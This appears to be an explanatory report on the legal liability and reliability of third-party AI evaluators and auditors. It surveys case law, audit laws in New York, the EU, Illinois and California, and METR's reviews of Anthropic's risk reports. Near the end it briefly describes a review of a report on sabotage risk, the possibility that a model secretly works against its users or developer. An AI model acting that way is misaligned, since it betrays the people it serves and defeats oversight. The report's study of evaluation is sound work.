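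Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal allowed a claim by a passenger injured when a home-built aircraft crashed. An inspector had certified it as airworthy although its propeller didn't match its gearbox. The inspector and the Popular Flying Association, which issued the certificate, relied on *The Nicholas H* and pointed out that the association was also a non-profit working for safety. The judges held that both owed the passenger a duty of care. He had suffered a personal injury, no international agreement allocated his risk, and the aircraft couldn't lawfully have flown without the certificate.

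The breast implant litigation shows how long such disputes can last. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone until regulators stopped it in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. PIP needed approval of its quality system to sell implants in the European Union, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had given it. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never checked PIP's business records or tested an implant.

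Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court accepted that the certification system existed to protect patients, but ruled that national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she could not prove that TÜV had such evidence. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the German court accepted that certifiers could be liable in principle.

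French courts issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015. France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018, partly because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV's companies negligent for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which excluded women who received their implants earlier. TÜV had argued throughout that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

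Personal injury distinguishes *Perrett* from *The Nicholas H*, but Schmitt lost because she failed to prove that the certifier had neglected something its job required. A claim against an AI evaluator could fail for the same reason. An evaluator whose contract covers 1,000 written prompts has no obvious duty to inspect the developer's servers. But if those prompts produce strong signs that the developer has supplied a different model from the one it sells, *Schmitt* suggests that continuing as normal could be careless.

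The power to stop a product is just as important. The aircraft couldn't fly without the inspector's certificate, and PIP couldn't sell in Europe without TÜV's. METR can't stop a model's release. Neither can an assessor hired under the White House Accord, because the Accord doesn't require a clean report before release. If a developer voluntarily promised not to release a model until an evaluator had approved it, that evaluator's position would be much closer to the aircraft inspector's.

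### Free speech and disclaimers

Evaluators in the United States would also invoke the First Amendment. Credit rating agencies have long argued that their ratings are opinions on matters of public interest and deserve the same protection as a newspaper editorial. Moody's won in *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999) after it published a negative view of a school district's bonds without being hired to rate them. The appeals court held that the view was too vague for anyone to prove false.

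The defence has worked less well for ratings written for a few buyers. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings the agencies had provided to a select group of investors. In 2014, a California appeals court likewise let the state's public pension fund pursue Moody's and Standard & Poor's over investments the fund had bought privately.

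Even books about physical dangers get considerable protection from liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The claim was against the publisher, not the authors, so the ruling is less reassuring for an evaluator that writes its own reports. The court also distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass.

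METR's general research is more like the encyclopedia, while a pass certificate that a hospital's software checks before loading a model is more like the chart. A developer's private report for five customers looks more like the ratings in *Abu Dhabi* than an editorial. So the free-speech defence seems strongest where the evaluator already has a good argument that it owed no duty.

A disclaimer works best against people who can read it before acting. An evaluator could state that its results cover one version of a model, that it hasn't assessed overall safety, and that customers shouldn't rely on the report when buying. A court would probably give this weight in a dispute with an insurer, but much less in a claim by an injured pedestrian who had never seen the report. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from using a notice to exclude liability for negligently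 causing death or injury.

### Suing a government institute

The US government can be sued only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many negligence claims over the work of federal employees, but two exceptions would protect CAISI from most claims about bad testing.

One exception covers misrepresentation, including careless misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid too much for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim. If a company bought a model because CAISI had overstated the model's security, its claim would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

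The other exception protects discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgement and policy. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to aviation officials who had only spot-checked an aircraft design before a fatal fire. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required, and officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

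This gives CAISI an incentive to keep its testing methods loose, because it has more legal protection when choices such as how many prompts to send are left to its judgement. A binding rule requiring staff to test in several languages would improve its testing but also make CAISI easier to sue.

The UK institute has no equivalent exceptions. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue a government department for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. Parliament has given some regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, protection from damages claims, but the institute doesn't seem to have any. The 1977 act on disclaimers also covers government departments.

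Claimants would still need to show a duty of care. In *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1987), depositors who lost money in a failed company sued the official who had registered it. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, held that he owed them no duty, partly because he didn't control the company's daily business. The institute has even less control over developers. However, it might have owed a duty during its own hacking exercise in July, when agents sent phishing emails to real software developers. If those emails had done damage, the victims could have argued that the institute created the danger itself.

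### Evaluators in a prospectus

Investors have a stronger claim against an evaluator that consents to being named as an expert under section 11. But a company generally doesn't need that consent if it presents a safety claim as its own, without attributing it to the evaluator. For example, Anthropic would probably need METR's consent to write "METR found that our model is safe to deploy" if it presented METR as an expert, but probably not to write "We believe our model is safe to deploy, and outside organisations test it".

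On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing had 33 exhibits and that the only expert consents among them came from two auditors. No evaluator had therefore consented to expert status in the original filing. The prospectus may still have named one, because a company can mention an evaluator without presenting it as an expert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but such a commitment is Anthropic's own statement and doesn't make the evaluators liable.

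The question could have become more pressing after the first filing. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. If Anthropic had asked to cite METR's conclusions as an expert's, METR would have had good reason to refuse. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR had agreed, it would have been answerable to investors for conclusions whose main support they couldn't see, and it might have needed Anthropic's confidential information to prove in court that its investigation was reasonable.

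### When the developer sues

A developer's best claim against an evaluator is usually breach of contract. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. If METR had published the redacted evidence anyway, Anthropic could have asked a court for damages and an order to take the material down, even if everything in it was true. Anthropic might also have sued over trade secrets.

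American law protects some disclosures to the government. For example, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official to report a suspected crime. It wouldn't protect an evaluator who published the secret on a blog.

English law is somewhat more protective of leaks in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a breathalyser manufacturer gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. An evaluator in London might rely on the case if a developer tried to suppress evidence of a serious danger, although a judge could reasonably ask why the evaluator hadn't gone to the authorities first.

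Defamation claims are harder for developers to win in the United States. *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) concerned a magazine's review of a loudspeaker, which said that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found this false because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. Bose still lost in the Supreme Court because it hadn't shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A major AI developer would probably have to meet the same test.

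A weak claim can still be expensive to defend. Suzuki sued the same publisher in 1996, alleging that its testers had changed a driving course until one of Suzuki's cars tipped up. An appeals court allowed the case to go to trial, and the parties settled in 2004 without any payment. Similarly, AI evaluators often rewrite prompts until a model misbehaves. They can reduce their legal risk by reporting how many attempts they made.

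Apollo has somewhat less protection in London. A company suing an evaluator for defamation in England must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, but it doesn't generally have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false. There is a defence for peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals, but it doesn't cover most evaluation reports.

Researchers who test public models without an invitation also face restrictions from developers, whose terms of service may forbid the attacks they need to try. A developer can close their accounts without going to court. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* links these threats to calls for a safe harbour. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger explained that existing protections for security research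 don't clearly cover tests for bias or other harmful outputs. He also asked for real examples of research that legal fears had stopped, so evidence of this effect may have been limited at the time.

Evaluators face less risk under criminal hacking law than they used to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to access information doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who asks a public chatbot adversarial questions is therefore probably safe, but bypassing a login or repeatedly returning under false names after a ban is riskier.

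Developers could still sue for breach of the terms, but judges may distrust their motives. X, the social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over data the group collected for reports critical of X. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

The ratings in this table are judgements from these precedents, and a single decision about an evaluator could change several of them.

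| Claimant | Claim | Main obstacle | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hacked during a test | Negligence | Proving recoverable loss and who caused the setup error | Fairly strong |
| Insurer that read a free public report | Negligent misrepresentation | No duty to an unlimited audience | Weak |
| Named customer of a commissioned report | Negligent misrepresentation | Disclaimers and proof of carelessness | Moderate to strong |
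| Person injured by a model | Negligence, including section 324A | Causation, and the evaluator's lack of control over release | Weak for public research, moderate for certification |
| Investor in a developer | Section 11 | The evaluator must have consented as an expert | Very weak without consent, potentially strong with it |
| Company that relied on CAISI | Federal Tort Claims Act | Misrepresentation exception | Very weak |
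| Developer whose secrets were published | Breach of contract or confidence | Limited public-interest and whistleblower defences | Strong |
| Developer that dislikes a finding | Defamation | In the US, proving knowing or reckless falsehood | Weak |

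## What happened where the law required outside audits of algorithms?

No court has yet ruled on how careful an AI evaluator must be, but some governments already require companies to hire outside auditors for their algorithms. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union soon did the same for the largest online platforms. Neither had a licensed profession of algorithm auditors when its requirement began.

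### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a retailer's software passes 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

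American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York City set no pass mark. Under the guidance in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audit is therefore more like an evaluator's count of failures than an auditor's opinion.

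The department defines an independent auditor as someone who "exercises objective and impartial judgment". It excludes:

- anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor
- anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool
- anyone with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or vendor.

Otherwise, anyone can be an auditor, without a licence, training, insurance or the department's approval. The law sets no standard of care and no penalty for careless auditing. Employers pay the fines, which start at $500. A consultancy that earned most of its income from a vendor's other projects would probably still count as independent.

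Employers and auditors also have wide discretion over the data. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 5,000 applicants can omit a group of 99. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other companies' data, even if those companies hired for different jobs, so a hospital hiring nurses could rely on an audit of how the tool treated applicants for cashier jobs.

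*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A rejected applicant trying to prove that an auditor was careless would have very little to cite. Some practitioners responded to the gaps in the rules by writing their own criteria, as in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists unreliable data among the problems the pair met while building a compliance tool for their auditing firm.

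### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers posted audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, and the students found 18.

The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists a decision, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Publishing the ratio could help a rejected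 applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is small.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people who worked with the law. The auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors only calculated the required ratios, while others offered a much broader examination.

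State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

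The department had particular difficulty enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It couldn't rely on complaints to find these employers, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the city still wouldn't routinely check whether the auditors had done them properly.

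### Europe's conditions for platform auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies less room to decide that they are exempt. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The audit covers duties such as removing illegal content, explaining recommendations and reducing risks to elections. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

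Article 37 has much stricter conditions for the auditor than Local Law 144:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't perform these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

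The ten-year limit is stricter in one respect than the American rule for financial audits, which requires audit partners to rotate but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The limit on other services is looser, because it covers only work related to the audited matters. EY can audit YouTube under the DSA while also auditing the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The Commission's delegated regulation on audits, adopted in October 2023, adds methods and a report template. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, a higher standard than limited assurance. For each duty, they give a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The regulation also sets out how a platform must verify its auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital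 Services Act*. The platform therefore vets its own auditor, and the EU created no oversight board to inspect the auditor's files.

### What the platform audits found

At the end of 2024, 19 providers published their first reports, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all the work and found that platforms had met, on average, more than 85% of the requirements.

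The auditors did criticise their clients. Every report in the first year except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG (2026) compared conclusions across the first two years:

| Conclusion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms may have fixed their problems, or auditors may have become more lenient. KPMG sells these audits, so it has some interest in favoring the first explanation. The percentages add up to 100 in both years, which suggests that they exclude duties on which an auditor gave no conclusion.

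Those omissions matter because the large firms often disclaimed a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The firms can reasonably argue that the Commission can demand evidence an auditor never sees, and may interpret the law differently. But readers then get no answer on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, a specialist consultancy, for its first audit. FTI gave negative conclusions even on duties under investigation, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a break from a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry group. X then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm, while every other platform kept its auditor.

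No public evidence proves that X dropped FTI because of its findings. A listed American company that changed its financial auditor would have to disclose recent disagreements with the old one, but Article 37 has no such rule. Other auditors may still conclude that critical findings could lose them a client. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine followed the Commission's own investigation, so it isn't clear how much the audit contributed.

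The published reports also differ in form. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a statement by Google's managers listing the duties they believe YouTube met, and the accountants' assurance report follows. FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), opens with a form identifying the company and the scope of the audit. BDO's report, published by X (2025), includes a management statement like Google's. SOC 2 reports also combine a management statement with an accountants' report.

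Accountants' assurance reports also usually name their intended users and disclaim responsibility to anyone else. An advertiser can read the audit report about YouTube for free but would struggle to sue over a mistake in it, because neither the law nor the auditor treats advertisers as clients.

DSA Observatory's review of the first audits highlights benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. For example, the act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way. If a platform decides that five days is timely and usually takes four, an auditor who accepts this benchmark can give a positive conclusion. The White House Accord's test of whether controls operate "as intended" has the same weakness.

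Auditors can reply that their professional standards require suitable criteria, that "timely" isn't one, and that the delegated regulation has platforms supply their benchmarks. This is a good defence of the auditors, who shouldn't have to set European legal standards themselves, but it doesn't justify the arrangement. Someone other than the platform should decide how many days count as "timely". The benchmarks are at least public now, and DSA Observatory counts their disclosure among the useful parts of the reports.

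### Certifiers with compulsory insurance

The EU AI Act comes closest to creating a regulated profession. Some high-risk AI systems will need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has assessed and designated. (TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants.) Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors. It can't help design high-risk AI systems or sell consulting services that conflict with its independence.

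The certifier must also carry appropriate liability insurance, unless its government takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. National law still largely determines when a careless certifier has to pay, as it did in Elisabeth Schmitt's case, but insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins in court can collect.

The EU's rules for certifiers have applied since August 2025, but it has postponed the duties on high-risk systems that would create demand for certification. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, most providers of systems for the listed uses can assess their own compliance. Outside certification will mainly affect some biometric systems and products that already need it, including many medical devices. General-purpose models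 don't need a certificate, though the EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators in some cases.

### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois is the only US state that requires annual outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

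New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators later removed it. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* states that New York still requires a single audit. It is probably describing the older version of New York's legislation, because Levi and colleagues and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both treat the audit as setting Illinois apart.

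Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few researchers. The lead auditor signs the report, which must disclose the team's conflicts of interest.

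The law doesn't expressly ban auditors from checking their own work. If Marlowe Pike, the consultancy from the earlier example, had designed a developer's chemical-weapons filter and then audited it, it could argue that disclosing this was enough. A court might disagree and find that such an audit isn't "independent", but the law doesn't define the word.

The auditor checks whether the developer has a safety framework that covers the required topics, and whether the developer follows it. The developer writes the framework, as platforms write their DSA benchmarks, so a company that makes modest promises could get a clean report more easily than one that makes ambitious ones.

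Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, and no generally accepted standards exist yet for auditing a frontier developer. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned during debate on the bill that private firms would have to make subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

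The security rules could cause more trouble because they let a developer protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and limiting the auditor's ability to take notes and to copy or keep documents. An auditor in Illinois might therefore be unable to keep the kind of file that financial auditors must keep. Without that file, it would be hard to investigate a bad audit, or for an auditor to show that the work was sound.

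The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact it, and state officials receive the redacted copy too. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but the law contains no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

### California registers the auditors

California regulates auditors of AI systems but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

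AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. From 2029, only a registered auditor may offer or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from auditing a system they materially designed. Members of the audit team may not discuss employment with the client during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the audited matter must wait a year before joining the audit. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit.

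Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must describe anything in scope that they couldn't examine. If they break the rules, the state can remove them from the registry. METR's usual research probably falls outside the law, because it doesn't test compliance with California's statutes.

Licensed accountants can follow the AICPA's ethics code and attestation standards instead of the new independence rules, which avoids duplication. Oddly, though, the new rules would flatly ban Marlowe Pike, as a security company, from auditing its own filter, but if it were an accounting firm, it could try to argue that the client had made the important decisions.

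The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. Officials must publish the criteria by 2028 and can plan how to suspend an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. The scheme is voluntary for developers. An earlier version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the approved standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a developer can show the jury a clean report but the injured person can dispute it.

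Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license such auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### What the laws left to contract

The biggest change has been publication. A company can bury a bad SOC 2 report, but a platform has to publish a bad DSA audit and respond to it in writing. New York's experience suggests that this works only if someone other than the company decides whether it needs an audit. The laws have done much less to regulate the assessors:

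| | New York City | DSA | EU AI Act | Illinois | California registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | Nobody | The platform vets it | A national authority | Nobody | The state registers it |
| Assessing its own work | Banned | Related services banned for a year before and after | Banned | No express ban | Banned, but accountants use their own code |
| Liability insurance | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
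| Penalty for a bad assessor | None | None | Loss of designation | None | Removal from registry |

Accounting firms remain accountable to their own profession under all five regimes. For other auditors, the contract with the client settles most of what the law leaves open, including the fee, the number of days, the number of tests, and how much the auditor pays if it makes a mistake. An Illinois developer could agree to cap the damages its auditor owes at the price of the audit. It would have little reason to negotiate protections for an insurer or hospital that reads the report later.

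The Illinois act preserves existing rights to sue but creates no new ones, so those readers would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Another Illinois statute protects licensed accountants from negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence that particular person. Specialist evaluators don't have this protection. If Deloitte and METR made the same careless mistake in the same kind of audit, a hospital that relied on the audit might have a better chance of suing METR.

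## How much should a reader rely on each kind of finding?

An assessment can give a reader information about whether a claim is true, and compensation if the claim proves false. A hospital that could sue METR but not Deloitte might still prefer Deloitte's report if it were more likely to be right, because the hospital would then be less likely to lose money at all.

### What a favourable report should do to a reader's beliefs

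This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the start-up with the chemistry tutor thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer's chemical-weapons filter works. The start-up then reads a favourable report from an assessor who passes 90% of the filters that work and 20% of those that don't.

Imagine 1,000 filters like this one. Of the 700 that work, 630 pass. Of the 300 that are broken, 60 pass. So 630 of the 690 favourable reports are right, and the start-up's belief should rise to about 91%:

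P(works | favourable) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

A more lenient assessor also passes 90% of the working filters, but passes 60% of the broken ones. Favourable reports then go to 630 working filters and 180 broken ones, so the start-up's belief that its filter works should rise only to about 78% (630 out of 810). The start-up can't tell from the report which assessor it has, because both might describe the filter in the same words.

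The gap between 91% and 78% matters more than it seems to. Suppose that launching the tutor would earn the start-up $1 million if the filter works and cost it $3 million if it doesn't. Launching makes sense only if the start-up is more than 75% sure, so at 70% it would stay out of the market. With the careful assessor, it launches after a favourable report and stays out after an unfavourable one, for an average gain of 0.63 × $1 million − 0.06 × $3 million = $450,000. With the lenient assessor, the average gain is 0.63 × $1 million − 0.18 × $3 million = $90,000. The lenient assessor's work is therefore worth a fifth as much, even though the two would agree about most filters. (If the start-up had already decided to launch whatever the report said, neither assessor's information would be worth anything to it.)

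The table shows some other invented assessors. In each case the start-up begins with a belief of 70%.

| Assessor | Passes a working filter | Passes a broken filter | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| Unskilled | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| Careful, but sometimes gets the wrong version | 90% | 37.5% | 85% | 27% |
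| More thorough because of liability | 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |
| More cautious because of liability | 45% | 10% | 91% | 59% |

A lack of independence mainly makes broken filters more likely to pass, since a developer with a working filter has no reason to want a bad report. A developer can also exploit honest assessors by hiring several and showing customers only the best result. If it hires three careful assessors whose mistakes are unrelated, at least one will pass a broken filter about 49% of the time, so a favourable report should raise the start-up's belief that the filter works only to 83%.

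An unskilled assessor may pass a filter that fails in Welsh, or fail a good filter because it mistakes a harmless chemistry answer for a dangerous one. Poor access can mislead even a skilled assessor. In the fourth row, a quarter of the developers with a broken filter give the assessor a working version, perhaps by accident, and the assessor tests that version without error.

Liability could produce the results in either of the last two rows. If the threat of a lawsuit makes an assessor try more disguised requests, fewer broken filters pass and favourable reports become more reliable. If it only makes the assessor reluctant to pass anything, favourable reports stay as reliable as before, but unfavourable ones become nearly useless, because a start-up that reads one would still think the filter more likely to work than not. Something like this seems to have happened to credit ratings after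 the Dodd-Frank Act, when investors reacted less to downgrades. Liability can also make assessors word their conclusions more vaguely, and a conclusion vague enough to fit every filter would leave the start-up still 70% confident that its filter works.

Real assessors can be worse than any in the table. Auditors in Gujarat reported that 7% of plants were over the particle limit, when the true share was 59%, so they must have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that were over it. A reader who knew that 41% of plants were within the limit could have been at most 44% confident that a plant with a clean report was one of them.

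### What a capped claim pays

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the start-up itself hired the careful assessor for $150,000, under a contract that caps the assessor's liability at that fee. The filter passes the assessment, then fails in use and costs the start-up $3 million. The start-up can recover money only if it proves that the assessor was careless. Careful assessors also miss some broken filters, so we assume the start-up has a 30% chance of proving it.

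The claim is then worth 0.3 × $150,000 = $45,000 on average, or 1.5% of the loss, before legal fees. A complete victory would return only 5% of the loss, so the start-up probably wouldn't sue. Without the cap, the same claim would be worth $900,000.

When the start-up chooses an assessor, though, it doesn't yet know whether it will have a claim. The careful assessor has a 6% chance of passing a broken filter here, so the capped claim adds only $2,700 to information worth $450,000. A lenient assessor who accepted unlimited liability would offer information worth $90,000 and a claim worth about $162,000 (0.18 × $900,000). The start-up should still choose the careful assessor with the cap.

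That preference depends on the start-up being able to act on the report. If a terrorist uses the chatbot to make a nerve agent, the victims will never have read the report or relied on it, and only compensation can help them afterwards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators approve broken safeguards. The closest thing to a public track record may be METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic states how dangerous it thinks its models are.

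In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly work against its users or developer. METR received an unredacted copy and other materials, and reviewed both the original report and a revised version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the revised version, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could improve the report with more analysis in some places.

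The next review, in May, was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this. METR criticised part of that evidence, a survey about how people used the model, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

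METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

"METR agrees that the risk is very low" would therefore be an accurate but poor summary of the May review, because it leaves out METR's finding that the evidence it was given was inadequate. By contrast, a financial auditor who found a client's evidence inadequate, then gathered enough elsewhere, could sign a clean opinion without telling investors about the problem.

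However, they learned about it rather late. Anthropic's report dated from February, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. A safety review can be out of date by the time it is published, whereas an audit of last year's accounts stays useful because it covers a period that has ended.

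### Almost twice as fast

The November review covered Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

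METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that research was going 1.97 times as fast by one of Anthropic's early indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". METR seems right that the public wording understated the acceleration. Anthropic can fairly reply that the wording was literally accurate because its best estimate was below two, but readers of the public report could not tell how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

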